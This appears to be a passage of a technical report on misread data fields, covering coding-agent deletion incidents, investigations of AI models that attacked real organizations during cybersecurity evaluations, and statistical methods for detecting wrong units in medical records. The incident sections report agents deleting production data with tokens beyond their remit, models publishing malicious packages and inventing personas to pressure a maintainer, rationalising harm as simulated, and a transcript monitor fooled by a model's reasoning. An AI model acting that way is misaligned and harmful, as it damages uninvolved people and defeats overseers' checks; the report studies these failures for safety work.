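Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied group discussion rather than tool use. They had models discuss questions over several rounds and classified the errors in 3,211 discussions that ended with a wrong answer. In 715 (22%), the models either failed to find the evidence they needed or attached it to the wrong entity, relationship or step. The study doesn't separate these two errors. In 55, the group treated answers as equivalent even though they referred to different people, dates or values. These categories can overlap.

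Only 14 discussions involved a misread tool result or source, but this doesn't show that misreading is rare. A model that correctly reads a passage about one person and applies it to another would count among the 715. The models also used tools less than a typical agent does, and they were open-weight models no more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, which is now well behind the best.

Errors with tools and evidence were about as common in successful discussions (39%) as in failed ones (38%), so groups evidently often recovered from them. An agent working on a live system may not be able to recover if its next action is to delete something.

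### Ambiguous columns in database queries

When an agent queries a database, it may never see the values it is using. It reads the schema, writes a query and gets back a result. Suppose a manager asks an agent for the average share price, and the database contains Siegel and Madnick's table of dollar and peseta prices with no currency column. The agent writes

```
SELECT AVG(price) FROM trades
```

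The database averages dollars with pesetas and returns a single number. It would have reported an error if the agent had misspelled "price", but it can't detect the mixed currencies. The exchange names might have alerted the agent, but the result doesn't include them.

Kate and colleagues' experiments show why agents can't solve this by reading every row instead. For 13 of the 15 models, writing a short program to extract the answer from a reply was more accurate than answering directly from it. Programs helped most when the question required filtering or combining many records. But models that saw only the schema sometimes wrote programs that failed because the schema left something out. One service's schema, for instance, didn't show that every price was text beginning with "USD". Models wrote the most accurate programs when they could also see the full reply, and even a shortened sample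 helped.

These were replies from web services, but the lesson probably applies to databases too, so an agent should look at some rows before it writes the query. It should also be careful with what it finds, because a program that removes "USD" to add up the prices deletes the only record of the currency. Looking at rows won't help when the unit appears nowhere in the data.

There is little evidence on how often units cause errors. Pitre and colleagues group mistakes in arithmetic, rounding, units and the representation of quantities into one category, which covers 25.9% of the failed discussions about companies' financial reports and 2.7% of the others. Since the category includes plain arithmetic mistakes, the share due to units must be lower, possibly much lower.

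### PocketOS: a deletion in the wrong environment

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab responded for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

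The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the programming tool Cursor. It was working in staging, an environment where developers test changes before they reach production, the live system customers use. When it found that some credentials didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

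Both accounts reproduce that command. It contains the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier, which begins "3d2c42fb". It does not indicate whether the volume belongs to staging or production. Railway confirms that it received the command with a valid token and carried it out.

When Crane later asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is true, the agent was wrong about what the identifier referred to. But it wrote this explanation when it could see the whole conversation and knew what had gone wrong, so it could have produced a plausible reason whether or not that reason had influenced the command. The explanation is also ambiguous, because the agent may have believed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may have had no idea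 and expected Railway to limit the damage.

What the agent wrote just before the command would be better evidence, but neither account includes it. Someone with the full record could also try resampling (rerunning the model from a chosen point in a recorded session) after adding a line stating that the volume contains production data. Abdelwahab suggests that agents often don't understand the difference between staging and production, but offers this as a general observation, not a finding from the logs.

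A mistake about what the identifier referred to could explain why the agent deleted the production volume, but not why it deleted a volume at all. Nobody had asked it to, and Crane reports that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a staging volume would also have broken this rule.

The token's permissions were a separate problem. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data, so he too made a type assumption. It gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab said it did, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. If the token had worked only in staging, the agent could have made the same mistake and received an error message.

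Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume immediately. The volume's backups appeared to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent Saturday reconstructing their bookings. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

### July: a live database in the field for a disposable one

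Three months later, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on that post, includes the command that caused it.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. Developers record each change to the structure in a file called a migration. To check these files, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds by applying the migrations in order. The agent ran a comparison and passed the live database's address as "--shadow-database-url", so Prisma emptied the live database.

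The reset affected all 22 tables. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared. Two of the tables vanished entirely because the outdated migrations didn't include them. The developer had backups and other sources for much of the data but still had to rebuild part of the site.

The address was valid, but it was for the live database, and the field was for a database that nobody needed to keep. According to Antipov's headline, the loss happened because the agent confused production with a test environment. The command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the address was for the live database and misunderstanding what Prisma does with a shadow database. A clear label on the live database would help if the agent confused the addresses, and a warning in Prisma's documentation would help if it misunderstood the option. The agent wrote that the database was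 destroyed and accepted the blame, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Antipov puts much of the responsibility on the access the developer had granted. The agent was connected directly to the live database and could run commands without approval. An account that could read tables but not delete them would have blocked the reset under either explanation.

### September: a link treated as a folder

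In September 2026, another developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the public evidence is now mainly news reports. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the deletion damaged the project's local Git data, which stores earlier versions of the files.

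The reported cause is a cleanup script the agent had written. The script failed to recognize certain Windows links, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies as junctions. A junction looks like a folder, but opening it leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Suppose a temporary folder contains a junction named "source" that leads to the real project. A correct script would delete only the junction, but one that treats it as an ordinary folder would go inside and delete all the project's files.

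If this report is right, the files disappeared because the script treated a junction, which is a type of link, as an ordinary folder. The agent's error came earlier, when it wrote a script that didn't distinguish links from folders. Human programmers make this kind of mistake too, as they did with the overflow on Ariane 5. The agent may have known what a junction is but not considered that the folder might contain one.

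The agent's later statement doesn't help us decide. The admission quoted in the title of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) acknowledges the damage but doesn't explain what the agent believed when it wrote the script. A log showing the script and the list of folders it received would be much more informative. Permissions also mattered, because the script could delete files throughout the project. If the agent had run it in an isolated copy of the temporary folder, with no access to the rest of the disk, the script couldn't have reached anything through the junction.

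Tom's Hardware reported two similar accidents with home directories, the folders that hold a user's personal files. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. Britain's air traffic software also confused two things that shared the name DVL, but it stopped when the route made no sense, whereas a delete command will delete any folder the user is allowed to delete.

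## AI agents that treated real systems as part of an exercise

The coding agents in these accidents misread an address, a folder or an identifier. In 2026, other AI agents made a much larger mistake about record status. They broke into real organizations' systems during security tests and usually described whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Investigators had complete transcripts of these runs and could rerun the models with altered inputs, so the evidence about them is far better than the evidence about the deletions.

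### What the models had reached

Developers use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from another machine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

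Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| Model | What it had reached | What it took this to be | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | Part of the exercise | Continued until its budget ran out |
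| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company taking part in the exercise | Continued until the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Part of a simulated internet | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Another organization's systems, near its target on the network | Targets for other competitors | Stopped after recognizing a real company |

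None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, so each model had to infer whether the systems it reached were real and whether they were in scope. The answers to these two questions can differ. The early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning steps referred to the systems it attacked as belonging to the exercise. It had also tried to end the task after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration, and it tried seven more times.

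Opus 4.7 gave the clearest example of an agent recognizing that a system was real but still treating it as part of the exercise. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After more than 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. This happened in four separate runs. A shared name also caused Britain's flight-planning software to confuse Deauville with Devil's Lake, but that software did not detect that there were two places. Opus 4.7 noticed that it had found a real website. It counted 433 people in the user list, called them "real app users", and began working out which of them was the flag.

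### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as a failure of its test setup. It had told the models in their prompts that there was no internet access, and it had assigned them to attack something. These exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic concluded that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It did criticize Mythos 5 for going as far as it did, whatever the model believed.

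Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, named two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment renamed these biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing, and recklessness means continuing to try to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because the evidence for them was what Claude said it believed.

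In both accounts, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated. The accounts differ on whether it had good grounds for doing so. The September experiments also tested whether it would have acted differently if it had known the internet was real.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI to reach its fictional target. Early on, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it wasn't on the real internet. According to the July account, it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, though the certificates were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date, which was correct, as proof that they were staged. When 15 outside systems installed the package, probably all of them security companies' scanners, Mythos 5 took them for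 scripted actors.

To test whether the model could have read these signs correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called incoming evidence real only three times, or about 1%. It attributed 72% of the evidence to the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

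The comparison is less decisive than the two percentages make it seem. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 was busy with a task and often didn't comment. Mythos 5 had also read the false statement that there was no internet access, and the copies hadn't. That difference in information can lead to different interpretations of the same evidence without any bias.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much to allow for this. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs were independent, ten would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely. They aren't independent, because a well-made simulation would look real in every output, so a sensible observer would change its mind more slowly.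 But it should not become more confident that it is in a simulation as it sees more evidence that the internet is real.

Mythos 5 apparently treated real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Some of the changes coincided with compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long transcript. The share fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the wording of the summaries may have influenced the answers too.

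The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without learning anything new about the target.

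Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into short English descriptions. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (19%), the descriptions included signs that the environment was real. But the descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence.

### Doubts that did not change its actions

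The researchers then resampled the model from two points in the transcript. At action 58, Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more simulated, for instance by changing the security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

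At action 67, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in about 11% of runs without the cues of realism and 88% with them. The share of runs in which it then acted outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant for the test, stayed near 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, and the cues had no clear effect. In one run, it said it was "proceeding regardless" after describing the registry as either real or a very complete simulation.

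The 88% includes runs in which Mythos 5 only remarked that the target might be real, so it doesn't measure how often the model knew that it was. When the researchers ended the runs by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this 17% of the time after cues of realism and 10% without them, and the margins of error overlapped. The cues therefore seem mainly to have raised a doubt, which Mythos 5 expressed before carrying on as often as it did without the cues. This is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

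A plainer cue had a much larger effect. When the researchers added one line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulated service nor a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. This is the strongest evidence that a false belief played some part in the incident, because the model changed its behavior when the line corrected that belief. It also suggests that the model needed near-certainty before it would stop.

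In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the model's input, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the message, in 45% when two did, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A misreading doesn't explain the decline well, since the message was still in the input and just as clear. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it is already on it, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents.

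### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

If Opus 4.7 already believed its target was real, cues that it was real should have made no difference. Anthropic checked this by resampling from the period when the model was attacking the real company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
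| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per row, which would mean the first two rows differ by one run. The model's behavior changed a great deal with information about permission, but not with information about whether the company was real.

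Its answers to questions fit this pattern. It said yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the organizers had made an arrangement with a real company, 27% that they had built the system themselves, and 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

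So a misread situation explains Opus 4.7's conduct better than Mythos 5's, but Opus 4.7 misread whether it had permission. It inferred permission from being able to reach the company and from the matching names. It didn't check, and it considered ownership or authorization in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had, so it could evidently have worked this out earlier. A 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company was also far too high to ignore.

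In August, Anthropic advised its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and the model has to reconcile it with conflicting evidence.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, and its decision to stop seemed encouraging in July, when Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. The September experiments suggest that the model stopped by luck. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognized a real company, letting it take up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

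Evidence that the situation was real had some effect. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the 5.5% dropped to zero. The model seldom concluded by itself that the situation was real, but it could act on that belief. When the researchers wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning and stated there that the situation was real, the model always backed away. It never did when they stated that the internet was simulated.

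Before the attack, the model had spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed. Some replies came back implausibly fast, for example, which suggested a simulation. The model classified 31% of its observations as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulated one, and called most of the rest ambiguous. A separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time judged 66% to be signs of a real system. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, but little of it can be explained by the model not stating a view, because it was deliberately examining the question.

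The model also had no way to quit without a penalty, even after its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours and the task became impossible. When the researchers changed the instructions to remove the penalty for quitting a broken task, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target down. When they kept the penalty and instead gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked nobody but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. A model that can't quit an impossible task will keep searching until it finds something it can mistake for a legitimate target.

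### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor is a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, including the agent's written reasoning. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

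The monitor also made a type assumption: it treated Mythos 5's statements about the environment as facts, although they were only claims by the system it was supposed to check. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor flagged only the reasoning, where the model had noticed the harm it was causing, and would probably have missed the incident without it. A newer monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment caught these behaviors reliably. It looks for a boundary crossing, so it doesn't have to decide whether the model's explanation is true.

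### The AISI incident

The false statement about internet access can't explain an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed in August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cybersecurity exercises. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

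In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, the model appeared to believe mistakenly that the project was connected to its task. This was an error about the referent, as with Opus 4.7's company, but Mythos 5 also called the people it was deceiving "personas".

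In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It thought the difficulty of the task had contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. Willison was not surprised by the result, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards and left internet access open. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failing: "they weren't being monitored".

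AISI published a follow-up in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They compacted the transcript into a summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with another model simulating the tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

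After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, though, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

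The experiments differed in several ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that one plain line stopped Mythos 5. The most important difference may be position. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's facts were in a long summary that also contained the model's plan. The scope reminders lost their effect quickly, so a fact that the model last read many turns ago could well have little effect. The tasks also differed, and Mythos 5 had already settled on its target by this point in AISI's transcript.

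Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion should sometimes produce errors in the other direction.

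### Training and newer models

Mythos 5 may have assumed it was in a simulation because simulations were common in its training. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may incline its models to make this assumption whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. It was right about the website, but it also inferred that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation, and it carried that inference into the incident.

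That doesn't prove the cause, since the behavior became less common as training went on. Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces it. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

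Newer models generally did better. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was out of scope and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. When Anthropic replayed the original transcripts, Opus 5 always declined to take the next step that Mythos 5 had taken. But it almost never declined in the internal research model's transcript, where Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time.

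Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party. The rates were 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much lower than Anthropic's, probably in part because Anthropic also counted other harmful acts, such as faking an identity.

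The improvement may be misleading, because newer Claude models much more often suspected that the exercise was testing their alignment, that is, whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave worse when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

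### How far a misread situation explains the conduct

All of these conclusions rest on two kinds of evidence, and both have weaknesses. One is what the models wrote, either in their reasoning or in answer to questions. Anthropic found that the phrasing of a question changed the answer, and Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning, so some of its answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since relying on such statements misled it in July.

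The other kind is resampling, which doesn't depend on a model's account of itself. But a resampled run starts with the model's earlier actions in the transcript, so the model may continue harmful behavior partly because the transcript already contains some. The researchers can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and other language models simulated many of the tool results and graded the behavior. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

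The one-line experiment also lacks a control like the one the glucose agent needed. A tool output with the phrase "not a range replica" is unusual in an exercise, and it may have made the model cautious in general. Anthropic could have checked this by adding a similar line about a permitted target. In 22% of runs, the model looked for a simulated alternative, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

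Outside scrutiny may help. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

On present evidence, a misreading explains much of what Opus 4.7 and the internal research model did. They attacked systems they believed were in scope, and they stopped when clearly corrected. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. Even if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it had put the chance of a real target at 5%. That was reason enough to leave the registry alone, and it could also have tested whether the target was real, as the internal research model tried to.

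## Detecting a misread field from its values

Checking an assumption about a data field means looking for evidence that would be different if the assumption were wrong. The field's values sometimes provide that evidence. If a hospital's weight column should be in kilograms and an adult's entry is 400, the value is probably in pounds.

The five kinds of test below are in order of how much they use besides the single value.

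| Test | What it needs | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage type | A value and its declared form | Whether a number is a number, or a date a date | Any value in the right form with the wrong meaning |
| Range | A value and limits for that quantity | Whether the value lies within the limits | A wrong reading that is also plausible |
| Distribution | Many values and a trusted set to compare them with | Whether the two sets are spread out similarly | A few wrong values among many, or values attached to the wrong patients |
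| Consistency between fields | Several fields from one record | Whether they fit together, as height and weight should | A consistent record about the wrong person |
| Semantic type | A column's values, its name, or both | What kind of thing the column holds | Any distinction the method has no type for, often including the unit |

### What each test adds

A storage-type check rarely rejects a good value, but it accepts every misreading in this report's glucose examples. (Some programming languages can also check units, provided a programmer has declared them.)

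Range checks catch more, but the limits are hard to set. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes prescribing software for children that calculates doses from body weight. Staff thought in pounds but prescribed by the kilogram, and entering pounds as kilograms would more than double a dose. Alerts for extreme weights could catch this error, but many of the hospital's patients really were extremely light because of chronic illness, and a growing number were obese. The developers worried that staff would start ignoring the alerts if they appeared too often.

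A comparison of distributions can identify the unit of a whole column. One common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For two sets of values, let F(x) and G(x) be the share of each set that is at or below x. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose a hospital sends glucose results without units, and 95% of them are below 15. Almost no results in mg/dL are that low, so D is about 0.95 when we compare them with other hospitals' mg/dL results. If we multiply the hospital's results by 18 and D falls close to zero, the original values were almost certainly in mmol/L.

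Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, used this method on a US collection of COVID-19 research data from 55 organizations and assigned a unit to 78.2% of the records that lacked one. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, a study of kidney patients, found up to six different units for creatinine in its sources, then also used distributions to assign unknown units.

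Distributions are much less reliable for identifying which test a column contains. In *BGLM*, Liu, Witteveen-Lane and colleagues (2022) matched each of 113 laboratory tests from one health system to the test with the most similar distribution in another dataset. Only 33% of the matches were correct. Accepting only the clearest matches raised this to 79% but left other tests unmatched. Their program also didn't compare units, which they acknowledged could produce false matches.

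Consistency checks can find errors in individual records. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* examined family doctors' records in Alberta, Canada, where women's recorded weights ranged from 1.8 to 477 kg. The researchers plotted height against weight and found a line of points at weights close to zero. Some of these could be typing errors, such as 10 for 100, and others could be heights in meters entered in the weight field. A range check would also reject a weight of 1.8 kg, but comparing it with the patient's height helps explain the error.

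Programs that recognize semantic types can save people from setting up these checks for every table. *An Explainable Header-Centric Framework for Large-Scale Semantic Table Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules to assign columns to 39 types, such as city, age and heart rate. Some types have numerical limits, so a program that recognizes a column of heart rates can also flag values outside the limits. But knowing that a column holds heart rates isn't enough to tell whether 0 means a stopped heart or, as in the pneumonia data, a normal or unmeasured heart rate.

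Recognizing a column is also easier than judging the entries in it. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Test*, describe a column of first names that includes "Omayra". A program can recognize the column from its other entries but give this one a low score because the name is uncommon. *Auto-Test* therefore learns separate thresholds for the column and the entry from a large collection of tables. One rule applies only if 85% of the entries score above 0.75 as country names, and then flags only entries that score below 0.01. This rule caught "Liechstein" in a column of countries, and a similar one caught "Germany" in a column of US state codes. The method was more accurate than GPT-4. But it relies on most of the column being right, so it won't detect the error if every entry is in the wrong unit.

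### Choosing between two units

When only two units are possible, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. Let q be the share of records in pounds, and let f_lb(x) and f_kg(x) be how often the value x occurs among records in pounds and in kilograms. Then

P(pounds | x) = q × f_lb(x) / [q × f_lb(x) + (1 − q) × f_kg(x)]

In a hypothetical hospital, adults' weights are normally distributed, with a mean of 80 kg and a standard deviation of 18 kg. In pounds, the mean is 176 and the standard deviation is 40. The weight column should be in kilograms, but 5% of the records are in pounds.

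| Recorded value | f_kg(x) | f_lb(x) | Probability of pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.0000115 | 0.00806 | 97% |
| 110 | 0.00553 | 0.00248 | 2% |

Few people weigh 150 kg, but 150 pounds is an ordinary weight, so a record of 150 is probably in pounds even though this hospital rarely uses pounds. A record of 110 is more likely to be a heavy person in kilograms than a light person in pounds. If the patient does weigh 110 pounds, or 50 kg, the error goes unnoticed, and a dose based on weight will be 2.2 times too large.

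A recorded weight of about 133 is equally likely to be in pounds or kilograms. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 records and converts every weight above 133 from pounds to kilograms. It will correct about 4,300 of the 5,000 records in pounds and miss about 700. It will also wrongly convert about 150 records of people who really weigh more than 133 kg. The missed records all belong to people who weigh less than 60 kg, the lightest patients, who are most at risk from an overdose.

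Other information about the patient would help with many of these cases. If the person with a recorded weight of 110 is 160 cm tall, 110 kg would give a body mass index of 43 and 110 pounds would give 19.5. An index of 19.5 is much more common, and a previous weight of 51 kg would make it almost certain that the unit is pounds.

Alipour, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Patient journey foundation models improve EHR data quality*, trained a model to predict units from a patient's whole history. It was right 98% of the time across 438 units, and its prediction for the same number changed with which unit made the body mass index plausible. Accuracy was lower for C-reactive protein, at 94% for mg/dL and 89% for mg/L, because this sign of inflammation has usual values that overlap in the two units. The researchers work for Truveta, the company that supplied the data. They could measure accuracy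 only where the right unit was known, and records without units may come from clinics with different habits.

The same reasoning extends to whole databases. *PClean* (Lew, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) is a programming language in which a user describes what the true data probably look like and how errors get into them. The program then infers the most likely true values from the recorded data. In a 2.2-million-row list of US physicians, it corrected a wrong city entry that appeared 152 times.

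The unit is usually much easier to detect for glucose than for weight. Nearly all glucose results fall between 40 and 400 mg/dL, which corresponds to 2.2 to 22 mmol/L. Since these ranges don't overlap, the number is enough to tell the unit of an ordinary result. A result of 120 must be in mg/dL, and a result of 6 is almost certainly in mmol/L. The exceptions are extreme results, such as that of the patient with 20 mg/dL, which looks like 20 mmol/L.

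### Correcting 6.34 billion laboratory records

*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* combined several of these tests in 2026, on a database covering about 10 million US cancer patients. Its program uses only the code for the test, the unit and the number, with the help of three tables that experts prepared by hand:

- The code table lists combinations of test and unit that don't belong together, with a better code for each. LOINC has separate codes for glucose by mass and glucose by moles, so a record with the first code and the unit mmol/L gets the second code. If a platelet count is in femtoliters, which measure volume, the table changes the test to average platelet volume.
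- The range table gives the expected unit for each code, the lowest and highest reasonable results, and the mean and median.
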